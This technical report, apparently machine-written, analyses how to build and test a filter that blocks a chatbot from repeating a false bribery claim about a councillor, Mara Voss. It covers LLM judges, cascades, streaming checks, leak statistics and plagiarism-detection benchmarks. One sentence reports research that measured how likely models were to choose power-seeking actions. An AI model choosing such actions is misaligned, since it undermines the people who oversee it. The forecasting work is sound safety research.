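Small models do this work well, but less so when it requires complex reasoning. Seo and colleagues tested MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether a document supports a statement. They used macro F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for each label and averages the two scores. MiniCheck scored 81.2 out of 100, against 88.7 for the best system, OpenAI's much larger o1 with nine worked examples in its instructions. The gap was small on scientific claims (89.8 against 93.2) but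 larger on a set that requires more complex reasoning, such as reading financial tables (59.3 against 75.1). Inferring a conviction from a prison sentence takes one step, so this weakness may matter little for Voss.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) compared how well a small entailment model and a language model found errors in text that models had written from source documents. The entailment model found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But on summaries, which reword their source, the entailment model's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone) was only 0.522, where guessing gives 0.5. This is more worrying for a Voss filter because it has to recognise rewordings, although comparing an answer with one short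 claim should be easier than comparing it with an article.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that receives written instructions and decides whether an answer asserts the target claim. The operator writes a specification S that states the claim and its exceptions. The filter sends the judge S, the user's question Q and the draft answer X. The judge returns a verdict without using a similarity formula, and the filter blocks the answer if judge(S, Q, X) = "asserts".

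A specification for Voss might read:

> The claim is that Mara Voss, councillor for Harbour Ward, was convicted of taking bribes. An answer asserts it if a reader who trusts the answer would have to conclude that this happened. Include stronger claims, such as a prison sentence for bribery, and sentences that take the conviction for granted. Include reports of the rumour that leave open whether it is true. Exclude denials, corrections, quotations that the answer rejects, and convictions of other people. Treat the answer as a reply to the user's question. Quote the sentence that asserts the claim, if there is one, then give the verdict.

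OpenAI released two models for this kind of work in October 2025. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they apply a policy that the developer supplies at the time of use. An operator can therefore add an exception by editing a sentence of the policy, without collecting examples or training a new model.

The judge's instructions affect its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues found that telling the judge which requirements an answer had to meet reduced false alarms more than any other information they gave it. Numbering the source's sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, which is a reason to ask for the quoted sentence. Adding worked examples improved 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested. The twelve texts about Voss could serve as examples, but the operator would then need new ones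 for testing.

The question to the judge should also avoid unnecessary negatives. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written with a prefix or with the word "not". "Does the answer assert the claim?" is therefore safer than "Is it untrue that the answer leaves the claim out?"

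The judge needs the user's question because a bare "Yes" asserts the claim in reply to one question and not in reply to another. A filter that receives only the answer has the same input in both cases, so unless it decides at random, it must block both or release both, and it will be wrong about one of them however good the judge is. Thaker and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where the answer was a single letter, and applied their filter to the question instead. For Voss, the filter may also need earlier messages, since the user may have asked only "Was she convicted?"

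The information a judge receives can matter more than the choice of judge. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the most capable judge scored an F1 of 0.217 without the source documents, while a mid-priced judge scored 0.336 with them. Including the question did not help on their data. This is only weak evidence against the argument about "Yes", which concerns answers that are incomplete without their question. A filter could save money by adding the question only to short answers.

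Given this specification and the conversation, a current judge would probably sort all twelve texts correctly. The insinuation is the least certain, because the result depends on whether the judge finds that readers would have to conclude there was a conviction.

### How accurate and consistent judges are

*Cordon-MAS* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents containing falsehoods, describes a test very close to the Voss problem. A judge received a known false claim and a model's answer, and had to decide whether the answer endorsed the claim, rejected it or did neither. Three people labelled 100 of the same answers, and their majority verdict matched the judge's on 98. According to the paper's text, both mismatches were hedged mentions, such as "some studies suggest", which the judge counted as endorsements. The paper's table, however, shows only one mismatch, an endorsement that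 the judge marked as unclear, so it is uncertain whether the judge missed any endorsements. The sample also contained only about 25 endorsements, too few to measure a low miss rate. The judge didn't receive the user's question either, so it could not have classified a bare "Yes".

Percentages of agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of texts are harmless, two raters who each call 90% of texts harmless at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

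κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge in *Cordon-MAS* had a kappa of 0.96.

*FPCO-Dialog* (2026) covers the related question of whether a reply corrects a false premise or goes along with it. On 360 replies from 20 models, the kappa between model judges and human labellers ranged from 0.83 to 0.86, and the kappa between two human labellers was 0.86. The two model judges agreed more closely with each other, at 0.96. If they tend to make the same mistakes, running both would add little protection.

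Finer distinctions are harder for both people and model judges. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge chose one of four categories to describe what happened to a claim after a user disagreed with it. Its kappa with a human rater was 0.52, and the kappa between two human raters was 0.54. On replies where both people chose the same category, the judge agreed with them 45% of the time. That rose to 85% when the researchers merged the categories into keeping the claim or dropping it. A filter only has to decide whether to block, so an operator should ask the judge for a yes-or-no verdict.

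In other recent tests, models judged whether a text supports a claim, which is close to judging whether the text entails it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model judge and two people sorted 70 pairs of claims and quotations, and any two of the three agreed on 89 to 91% of them. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one person on 90% of claims and with another on 95%. It flagged all 46 claims that the second person considered unsupported. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first person had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly, so some of what counts as error here is disagreement about how strictly to judge support.

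A judge can also have high agreement with people but mediocre recall. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) decided whether an answer to a legal question matched the official one, and it agreed with people 88.3% of the time. People accepted 72% of all answers as matches. The judge and people both accepted 61.2% of all answers, which gives the judge a recall of 85%. Its false positive rate was only about 3%. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the official one but less specific. A judge with the same tendency might let through a vague assertion of Voss's guilt, so the specification has to state how vague an answer can be and still count.

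Judges also vary from run to run. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models whether summaries were consistent with their articles, running each request three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between runs and 0.8 is the usual standard, the models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. A majority vote over the three runs raised the best model's balanced accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.6%. If its errors had been independent between runs, voting would have raised it to about 89%. Voting helped little because most of the errors must have recurred on every run. Turning off the randomness made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate, at 79.2%.

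Newer judges are more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), single verdicts from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched each model's own majority verdict 98 to 99% of the time. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, which leaves more room for taste than the question about Voss. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily accurate, though. A small model, Qwen 3 8B, was among the most repeatable judges in the test, yet on one set of questions it changed 37% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Close calls also need many votes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which also had judges compare answers, found that it took an average of 11 votes to match the verdict of 50 votes with 95% probability. An operator could hardly afford 11 votes on every answer, but might pay for them on the few answers where the first two or three votes disagree.

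Disagreement between judges also helps identify ambiguous cases. Seo and colleagues' two best models agreed on 85% of clear cases but only 69% of cases that people had marked as ambiguous. A filter could send disputed answers to a person or add a correction instead of blocking them.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Few of a large chatbot's answers have anything to do with Voss, so running a judge on all of them would waste money. Filters usually use a cascade instead, in which a cheap search picks out every answer that might assert the claim and an entailment model or judge then checks only those. Suppose the search costs 1 unit per answer, the judge costs 1,000, and 1% of answers reach the judge. The average cost is then 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11 units per answer, compared with 1,000 for judging everything.

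The price of this saving is that the judge never receives what the search missed. If r₁ is the search's recall and r₂ is the judge's recall on the assertions that reach it, then

total recall = r₁ × r₂

If the search finds 95% of statements of the false claim and the judge recognises 98% of those, the cascade catches 93%. Even a perfect judge could not raise this above 95%. False positive rates also multiply, so the cascade blocks fewer truthful mentions. If the search picks out 30% of truthful mentions and the judge wrongly blocks 5% of those, the cascade blocks only 1.5%. The first stage should have a very low threshold, because the second can correct its false alarms but not its misses.

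For a single claim about a little-known person, the first stage can be very broad, selecting every conversation in which the question, the answer or an earlier message contains "Voss", "Harbour Ward" or a reference to the bribery trial. The word list should include the name in other alphabets, and an embedding search can find descriptions missing from the list. This stage would find all twelve texts, including the "Yes", because the name is in the question. People seldom ask about a local councillor, so the judge could examine every selected conversation with little computation.

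An operator with thousands of target claims also needs the first stage to choose which ones to test, because putting many into one request can make a weak judge less accurate. When Thaker and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7b, a small model from 2023, whether a text was about either of two authors, the system still answered 75% of the questions about other authors correctly. With ten authors on the list, it answered only 10% correctly. Newer judges are better at applying several rules at once. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a test in which a judge got credit only if its verdict was right under every one of several policies. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better than the larger general model gpt-5-thinking.

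The first stage can also reduce how much text the judge has to process. A judge kept 98% of its recall when Kumar and colleagues gave it only the 11% of the source closest to the claims it was checking. For Voss, a filter that selected the closest sentences would also have to pass on the sentences around them, because one of those might contain the correction.

### Checking an answer while it streams

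A filter that waits for the end of a streamed answer either delays the whole text or acts after the user has seen it. A streaming check examines the unfinished answer instead. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the most fine-grained version, in which a check after every token receives the user's message and everything written so far, then lets the model continue or stops it. The check has no access to later words, so "Voss was convicted of taking bribes, according to a rumour that has no basis" looks like an assertion until the model writes the second half.

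Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, check after each sentence. While the model writes a sentence, the guard examines the answer up to the end of the previous one, and the user receives only sentences that have passed. If x is the user's message and y the answer up to the end of sentence i, the guard stops the answer when

p(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η

where η is the threshold. The reader stays about a sentence behind the model, which hardly slows the display after the start. In tests on harmful content, the guard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe ones. Nobody should carry those figures over to false claims about a person, where the wording of a single sentence may decide the matter.

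Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm, since one wrong verdict stops the answer. If each check gave a false alarm 1% of the time and the errors were independent, an answer of ten sentences would have a 9.6% chance of being stopped wrongly. In practice the errors are correlated, because each check covers most of the same text as the one before.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a guard to forecast from unfinished text whether harmful content is likely to follow, so the guard can stop an answer before that content appears. This seems risky for Voss, because an answer that begins "Mara Voss became known through a bribery trial" could continue with either the true story or the false one.

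Default settings may favour speed. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* sets the check to run on chunks of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk. If Voss's name appears more than 50 tokens before a chunk that says "a jury convicted her of it", the text being checked doesn't show who "her" is. By default, users also receive each chunk before the check runs, so they may read the claim before the filter can stop it. An operator can turn that setting off, or keep streaming for most conversations and hold back the whole answer only when Voss comes up, so that other users don't have to wait.

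## What "reliably" requires: misses, false alarms and testing at scale

An operator who tells Voss that a filter works reliably could mean that it catches nearly all false answers in ordinary traffic, that it catches nearly all false answers of every type, or that no false answer will reach a user for, say, a month. A filter can meet the first standard and fail the other two. Suppose the model generates the false claim 100 times a day, 95 times in English and five times in Spanish, and the filter catches all the English answers and none of the Spanish ones. Its average recall is 95%, but its recall on the worst type of rewording is zero, and five users a day read that Voss took bribes.

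Average recall hides the problem because it weights each type by how common it is. If many people in Harbour Ward speak Spanish, those five answers may hurt Voss disproportionately. But recall on the worst type depends on how finely someone divides the types. If "Spanish answers of exactly 14 words" counts as a type, almost any filter that makes mistakes will have a type it always misses. The operator therefore has to settle the list of types before the test.

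Court orders come closest to requiring that a filter have no misses. In one such order, LG München I found that Google could not rule out a repetition.

### One day of traffic

Suppose the chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, which is modest by current standards. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), OpenAI has over a billion users. If each asked one question a week, they would get more than 140 million answers a day. The bribery trial is in the news, so 1,000 of the chatbot's daily answers are truthful mentions, and 100 assert the target claim. The filter has a recall of 95%. It wrongly blocks 5% of truthful mentions and 0.01% of all other answers.

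| Kind of answer | Per day | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the target claim | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Truthful mention | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Anything else | 9,998,900 | 1,000 | 9,997,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 1,145 | 9,998,855 |

Five false answers reach users, and the filter blocks about 1,050 good ones. Only 95 of the 1,145 blocked answers assert the claim, so precision is about 8%. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 produces many false alarms, because unrelated answers outnumber the false ones by about 100,000 to one.

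The general relation is easiest to see in odds. If π is the share of all answers that assert the claim, r the recall and f the false positive rate over all the other answers, then

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Here π is one in 100,000, so for half of the blocked answers to be false, recall has to be about 100,000 times the false positive rate. False alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the target is far more common. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for detecting made-up references in scientific papers, calculates that if 2% of references are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are fine.

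If the error rate on unrelated answers fell to one in a million, the filter would wrongly block about ten of them a day, and precision would rise to 95/155, or 61%. A cascade could reach that rate if its search passed one in 1,000 unrelated answers to its judge and the judge wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of those. A general moderation model running on every answer probably could not. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared models that screen for harmful content and found that the dedicated model Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless test items, while general-purpose language models averaged 32.9%. Those items were probably harder to classify than a recipe or a homework answer, but 4.8% of this chatbot's traffic would be 480,000 answers a day.

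Of the 60 remaining false alarms, 50 are truthful mentions and ten are unrelated answers. Eliminating those ten would raise precision only to 66%, and the filter would still block one truthful mention in 20.

Precision can also fall while fewer false answers are getting out. If the developer retrained the model so that it drafted the claim ten times a day instead of 100, the improved filter's precision would drop from 61% to 14%, although the filter worked as well as before. *HALLMARK* notes that recall and the false positive rate don't depend on how common the bad cases are, so a ranking of tools by both carries over to other settings. Recall and the false positive rate are therefore the better measures of a filter, and precision mainly helps to estimate how many good answers it blocks.

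### How leaks add up

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use answer billions a day. If answer i has a probability pᵢ of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure in n answers is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of the 100 false answers a day has the same probability m of getting past the filter, the chance of a day without a leak is (1 − m)^100. For 30 days the exponent is 3,000, and for a year it is 36,500.

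| Recall | No leak in a day | No leak in 30 days | No leak in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 5% | practically 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 74% | 3% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 97% | 69% |

A filter with 99.9% recall will almost certainly let the claim through within a month, even though most people would call it reliable. To have a 95% chance of a month without leaks, the filter can miss only about one in 58,000 instances of the claim.

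These figures assume that leaks happen independently. But a news story may lead thousands of users to ask the same question, and if the filter misses the model's usual answer, many leaks will happen at about the same time. Months without leaks would then be more common than the table suggests, but the worst days would have many more leaks.

How often the model drafts the claim matters as much as the miss rate. If the claim is about a councillor whom few people ask about, the model might draft it once a day. A filter with 99.9% recall would then have a 97% chance of catching every instance in a month.

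### What a test without misses proves

Suppose the filter catches every rewording in a test. A filter with miss rate m gets through n independent rewordings without a miss with probability (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives roughly

m ≈ 3/n

If the true miss rate were above 3/n, the filter would have less than a 5% chance of catching all n rewordings. Catching them all therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below 0.1%, the operator needs about 3,000 rewordings. The same calculation appears in the table above, where there are 3,000 false answers in 30 days and a filter with 99.9% recall has a 5% chance of catching them all.

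Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that nobody in a drug trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that a drug never causes the effect. The rule works well only for samples larger than about 30, so the eight assertions among the twelve texts about Voss need the exact calculation. It shows that a filter could catch all eight and still have a miss rate as high as 31%.

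The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. For a filter, the subgroups are types of rewording. If the operator spreads 3,000 rewordings evenly over eight types, each type gets 375, and catching all of them shows only that the miss rate for each type is below 0.8%. Showing that every type's miss rate is below 0.1% takes 24,000 rewordings, again with no misses.

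The more familiar way of calculating an error bar fails when the filter catches every text in a test. It takes the standard error as the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share of correct results and n is the number of texts. When s is 1, the error bar has no width, even after a test with five texts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars, which rest on the central limit theorem, for any test with fewer than a few hundred items.

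A single miss in 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The operator will want to check that text first, because at such low rates the person who labelled it is as likely to have made a mistake as the filter. If the filter was wrong and the operator fixes it, the repaired filter needs to be tested on rewordings that weren't used in the repair, since rerunning the same test proves little.

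Testing cannot realistically show that a filter meets the no-leak standard at this volume of traffic. To show a miss rate of one in 58,000, the operator would need to test about 175,000 independent rewordings, which is nearly five years' worth of the model's false answers at 100 a day.

Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure how often the model's answers to each prompt show the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among many more prompts. In one experiment, they varied a model's standing instructions and measured how likely it was to choose actions such as seeking power. From at most 1,000 sets of instructions, they forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000, with an average error of 0.05. An operator could do the same with questions about Voss by measuring how often the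 answer to each one asserts the claim and gets past the filter. The forecast assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same population, and the researchers did not study what happens when they differ.

### Why 3,000 rewordings may count as far fewer

Asking a language model is the quickest way to get 3,000 rewordings, but they may be small variations on a few dozen sentences. A filter that catches "a jury found Voss guilty of bribery" will almost certainly catch "a jury found Voss guilty of bribery on Monday", so testing the second sentence adds almost no evidence that the filter is reliable.

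*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large on a set of mathematics questions that each appear in several languages, and three times as large on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Translating 300 English rewordings into nine more languages therefore gives 3,000 texts, but they provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated texts would.

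A formula from survey research, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model tests, gives a rough idea of the loss. If the texts come in groups of k and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the operator should divide the number of texts by

1 + ρ(k − 1)

With 60 groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the 3,000 rewordings are equivalent to about 508 independent ones, and a perfect result puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the miss rate. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 118, and the bound rises to 2.5%. A perfect result gives no information about the correlation, since every text has the same outcome, so the operator has to guess it or estimate it by running a weaker filter on the same texts.

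Language models seem to write more uniformly than people. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. The two sets varied equally in meaning, but the average stylistic distance between two essays was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. This lack of stylistic variety is a problem for a test set, because the rewordings have a fixed meaning and can vary only in expression.

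Using several models helps less than one might hope, because different models can give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that much of the measured similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt, though they find that some remains after allowing for this. Whatever the cause, the similarity is still a problem for an operator who sends 25 models the same request to reword a sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more diverse, so the operator should ask for particular types, tones and lengths.

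Another risk is that, if similar models write the test and act as the judge, the writer may never produce a wording the judge doesn't recognise. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

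### Building the test set

The best test examples for measuring average recall are the chatbot's own false answers, because the filter will have to catch these. The operator can turn the filter off in a test copy, ask many different questions about Voss and collect the answers that assert the claim. Miller warns that several answers to one question are not independent, so 3,000 questions asked once are better than 30 questions asked 100 times. The questions should come from real users where possible, since engineers who know about the problem ask about it differently.

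Such a collection will contain few examples of the rare types, so the operator has to write those separately. *HateCheck* (2020), a test set for programs that detect hate speech, is a good model. It is based on interviews with people from civil society groups about what such programs get wrong. Each type of problem has its own set of short texts, including harmless ones that resemble the hateful ones. The programs tested did badly on negated hate and on replies that condemn hate speech. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages, with up to 27 types of test in each.

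For Voss, each type of assertion would need truthful mentions that resemble it, in every language the chatbot commonly uses. The operator should report results for the handwritten texts separately from those for the chatbot's own answers, because an average over both would describe neither ordinary traffic nor any one type of assertion.

### Thresholds that don't carry over

A threshold that works for one claim may fail for another because true answers resemble some false claims more closely than others. True answers about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac are mostly about music and would score low for similarity to the false claim, except for those about the mix-up itself. A fairly loose threshold would therefore block few of them. True answers about Voss are about a bribery trial, and the same threshold would block many of them.

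Published similarity thresholds vary widely. *FACTors* (2025), a collection of fact-checks, needed a cosine similarity of 0.88 for 95% of its claim matches to be correct. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), which looked for supposedly new claims that repeat older ones, was most accurate at about 0.6. The two had different aims and used different embedding models, and the choice of model alone can make a large difference. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), unrelated questions averaged a similarity of about 0 with one model and about 0.7 with another. A threshold of 0.55 with the first model corresponded to 0.85 with the second, so an operator who upgrades the embedding model has to set every threshold again.

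Using one very strict threshold for every claim would lower recall too much. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a program that matches questions with the same meaning and found that a threshold strict enough for 97% precision left recall at about 20%.

A threshold set on the right data can still go out of date. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, studied systems that save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. They set a threshold on the first tenth of a stream of questions so that at most 1% of questions would get a wrong answer. When later questions came from different categories, the error rate ended at 11 to 12.5 times that limit. For Voss, an appeal in the bribery case or a new version of the chatbot could similarly change the answers the filter has to check.

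The operator therefore has to keep measuring after launch. Reading random answers from the whole service is hopeless, since a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing even one of the day's five leaks. The operator can instead sample from the answers about Voss that the filter is about to release, of which there are only 955 a day in the example. Cui and colleagues use a check of this kind, which takes out a random share φ of the cases the system would have let through and examines them. If A of those turn out to be wrong, the estimated number of errors among the rest is

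A × (1 − φ) / φ

Suppose the operator holds back a tenth of these answers, about 96 a day, and a person reviewing them finds 15 false ones in a month. The operator can then estimate that about 135 other false answers reached users. Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average whatever order the cases arrive in, so it keeps working when the traffic changes. It leaves out false answers that the search didn't recognise as being about Voss.

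## Evidence from plagiarism detection: how recall falls as rewording deepens

Measuring a filter's recall takes thousands of labelled rewordings, and few operators have that many. Plagiarism researchers have been building such collections since 2009. Like a filter, a plagiarism detector has to recognise a known text in other words. Researchers who make the copies themselves know how heavily they disguised each one, so they can measure how recall changes as the rewording deepens.

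Much of the evidence comes from PAN, a series of workshops on text forensics that began in 2007. PAN runs competitions in which teams write software and the organisers score it against known answers. Plagiarism detection was a main task until 2015 and returned in 2025 with plagiarism generated by language models.

### How PAN scores a detector

PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* describes the usual task, in which software receives two documents and must mark every passage in one that reuses text from the other. Recall is the share of the copied text that the software marks, and precision is the share of the marked text that is copied. PAN counts characters, so software that marks half of a copied passage gets half the credit. Micro-averaged figures give long passages more weight, while macro-averaged figures count every passage equally.

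PAN also measures granularity, the average number of separate detections for each copied passage that the software finds. All three measures go into a single score:

plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

Here F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the software marks each passage once, granularity is 1, the logarithm is 1, and plagdet equals F1. If it marks each passage in three pieces, the logarithm is 2 and the score is halved. This penalty makes sense for an examiner who has to read through the results, but a filter needs only one detection to block an answer, so recall and precision are more useful here than plagdet.

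### Copies made by people and by simple software

*Overview of the 3rd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Eiselt and colleagues, 2011) gives the clearest figures for different levels of disguise. The competition tested nine detectors on a collection with about 61,000 copied passages. The table shows the winning detector's recall.

| How the passage was disguised | Share of copied passages | Recall |
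|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18% | 0.97 |
| Lightly, by software | 32% | 0.56 |
| Paraphrased by a person | 8% | 0.33 |
| Heavily, by software | 31% | 0.08 |
| Machine translation | 10% | 0.88 |
| Machine translation corrected by a person | 1% | 0.26 |

The figure for text heavily disguised by software is a poor guide to detecting a chatbot's rewordings. The programs shuffled, dropped and replaced words with little regard for meaning, often producing sentences that nobody would write. Paraphrases by people are more like a chatbot's, and the winning detector missed two thirds of that text. Its precision on the same passages was 0.99, so nearly all the text it marked was copied.

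The two rows for translation differ more than one might expect. Detectors typically ran foreign documents through Google Translate or a similar service before comparing them. If a machine had also translated the copy, the two English versions were probably much alike. Once a person had improved the wording, the detectors lost that advantage. An operator who translates Spanish answers about Voss into English before filtering them should therefore not test the filter only on machine-translated examples.

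The average score depends heavily on the mix of passages tested. Earlier competitions had contained more verbatim copies, and Potthast and colleagues warned that the resulting high scores could make plagiarism detection look nearly solved when it wasn't. They cut the share of verbatim copies, and scores fell. An operator could overestimate a filter in the same way by testing it mostly on sentences that contain "Voss" and "convicted".

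The evidence on passage length is less clear. Potthast and colleagues state that detectors did worse on short passages (under 150 words), but the winner's recall was 0.14 on short passages, 0.21 on medium ones and 0.09 on those above 1,150 words. All three figures are below its overall recall of 0.40, so the overall figure can't be an ordinary average of the three. The organisers must have calculated the breakdown differently, which makes it weak evidence about the effect of length.

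*Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing* (Barrón-Cedeño, 2013) analyses the wording of copies from the previous year's competition in more detail. Plagiarists most often replaced individual words, such as "bribes" with "kickbacks", and their versions tended to be shorter than the originals. Copies were harder to detect when they combined many changes or used more complex ones. Depth of rewording therefore depends partly on how many changes a sentence contains, and a test set should include examples that change the vocabulary, grammar and order of information at once.

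### Copies made by language models

Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) updated the test in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. They paired scientific articles on similar subjects and replaced some paragraphs in one with reworded paragraphs from the other. Three language models did the rewording: Llama 3.3, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and a small Mistral model. The collection has about 78,000 pairs of documents.

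The models received three kinds of instruction. The simple one, used for 60% of the copied paragraphs, was only to paraphrase the text for professional readers. The results often changed too little, particularly in passages with formulas, so the default instruction, used for another 30%, was to reword the text thoroughly, keeping few words in common with the original. The complex instruction, used for the last 10%, was to rephrase the text completely, and it usually included the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

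The organisers compared the teams' software with several simple methods of their own, including one they had used in 2012 that looks for runs of words shared by both documents. They also ran most of the software on an older test set. The figures below are micro-averaged.

| Method | Recall, 2025 data | Precision, 2025 data | Recall, older data | Precision, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of words | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
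| Linq embeddings | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Foshan University: E5 embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Team jrluo: word filter, then a trained classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The older data almost certainly come from 2012, the year given in the paper's discussion and tables, although its abstract gives 2015. There also seems to have been no single test set in 2015, since *Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection* (Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues, 2015) examines five collections that participants submitted for that year's task.

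Matching runs of words found almost nothing in the 2025 data. The method's precision also fell, probably because many of the remaining matches were stock phrases that two articles on the same subject would share anyway. Yet *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 copies as "near-verbatim". If word matching can miss even near-verbatim copies written by language models, a pattern for the Voss claim has little chance of catching most rewordings.

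The best embedding method did far better. It compared each paragraph with the closest one in the source document and counted a match if the similarity exceeded a threshold, much as an embedding filter would. With Linq, a model specialised for finding texts, it had a recall of 0.82, so it still missed almost a fifth of the copied text. About two fifths of what it marked was not copied. The same method had a recall of only 0.36 with Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters. An operator would do better to choose a model specialised for finding texts than the largest one available.

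Linq's recall was lower on the older data partly because it compared whole paragraphs, whereas the copied passages in that data could be as short as a sentence or part of one. It also split each passage it found into about eight pieces. Splitting lowers the plagdet score, which fell from 0.61 to 0.17, but doesn't affect F1, which fell only from 0.68 to 0.55.

This explanation doesn't apply to Foshan University's software, which compared sentences. Its recall still fell from 0.57 to 0.03. Like the other methods, it used a threshold set on the 2025 training data. Greiner-Petter and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked well when the data changed. An operator therefore has reason to distrust a vendor's recall figure if it was measured on texts unlike the chatbot's answers.

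Team jrluo's system discarded sentence pairs with too few words in common and passed the rest to a classifier. The organisers suspect that its recall was low because the first step discarded too many pairs.

#### Recall by depth of rewording

Almost every method had its highest recall on copies made with the simple instruction, and all had their lowest on copies made with the complex one. Some methods were much less sensitive to the instruction than others, and Foshan University's recall stayed fairly stable across all three. The paper's discussion gives this order but not the size of each drop.

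A method's overall recall mostly reflects how well it detects the lightest rewording, because 60% of the copied paragraphs come from the simple instruction and only 10% from the complex one.

The default and complex instructions also allowed the models to add general knowledge, so some of the lost recall may come from new content rather than new wording. A filter would face the same complication in practice, because a chatbot that repeats the Voss claim will often add a date, a sentence or a remark about the councillor's career.

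Detection also depended on which model did the rewording. Nearly all methods detected Mistral's copies more easily, perhaps because the small model paraphrased less well. It also had trouble following the instructions and sometimes got stuck repeating itself. A filter tested on rewordings from a weak model may therefore do worse on answers from a strong one.

#### Innocent paragraphs on the same subject

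The 2025 data also contain "altered" paragraphs, which a language model reworded without copying anything from the source document. They are meant to expose software that merely recognises machine writing. They are also useful for assessing a filter because, like truthful mentions, they cover the same subject as the source without repeating it.

The teams' software marked altered paragraphs less often than copied ones, but the difference was at most about 20%. The embedding method did worse with Llama and another general-purpose model, Qwen2. It marked a larger share of the altered paragraphs than of the copied ones, twice as large with Llama. The organisers attribute this to their deliberate pairing of articles on similar subjects, which gave even unrelated paragraphs similar embeddings. Truthful and false answers about Voss are at least as close in subject.

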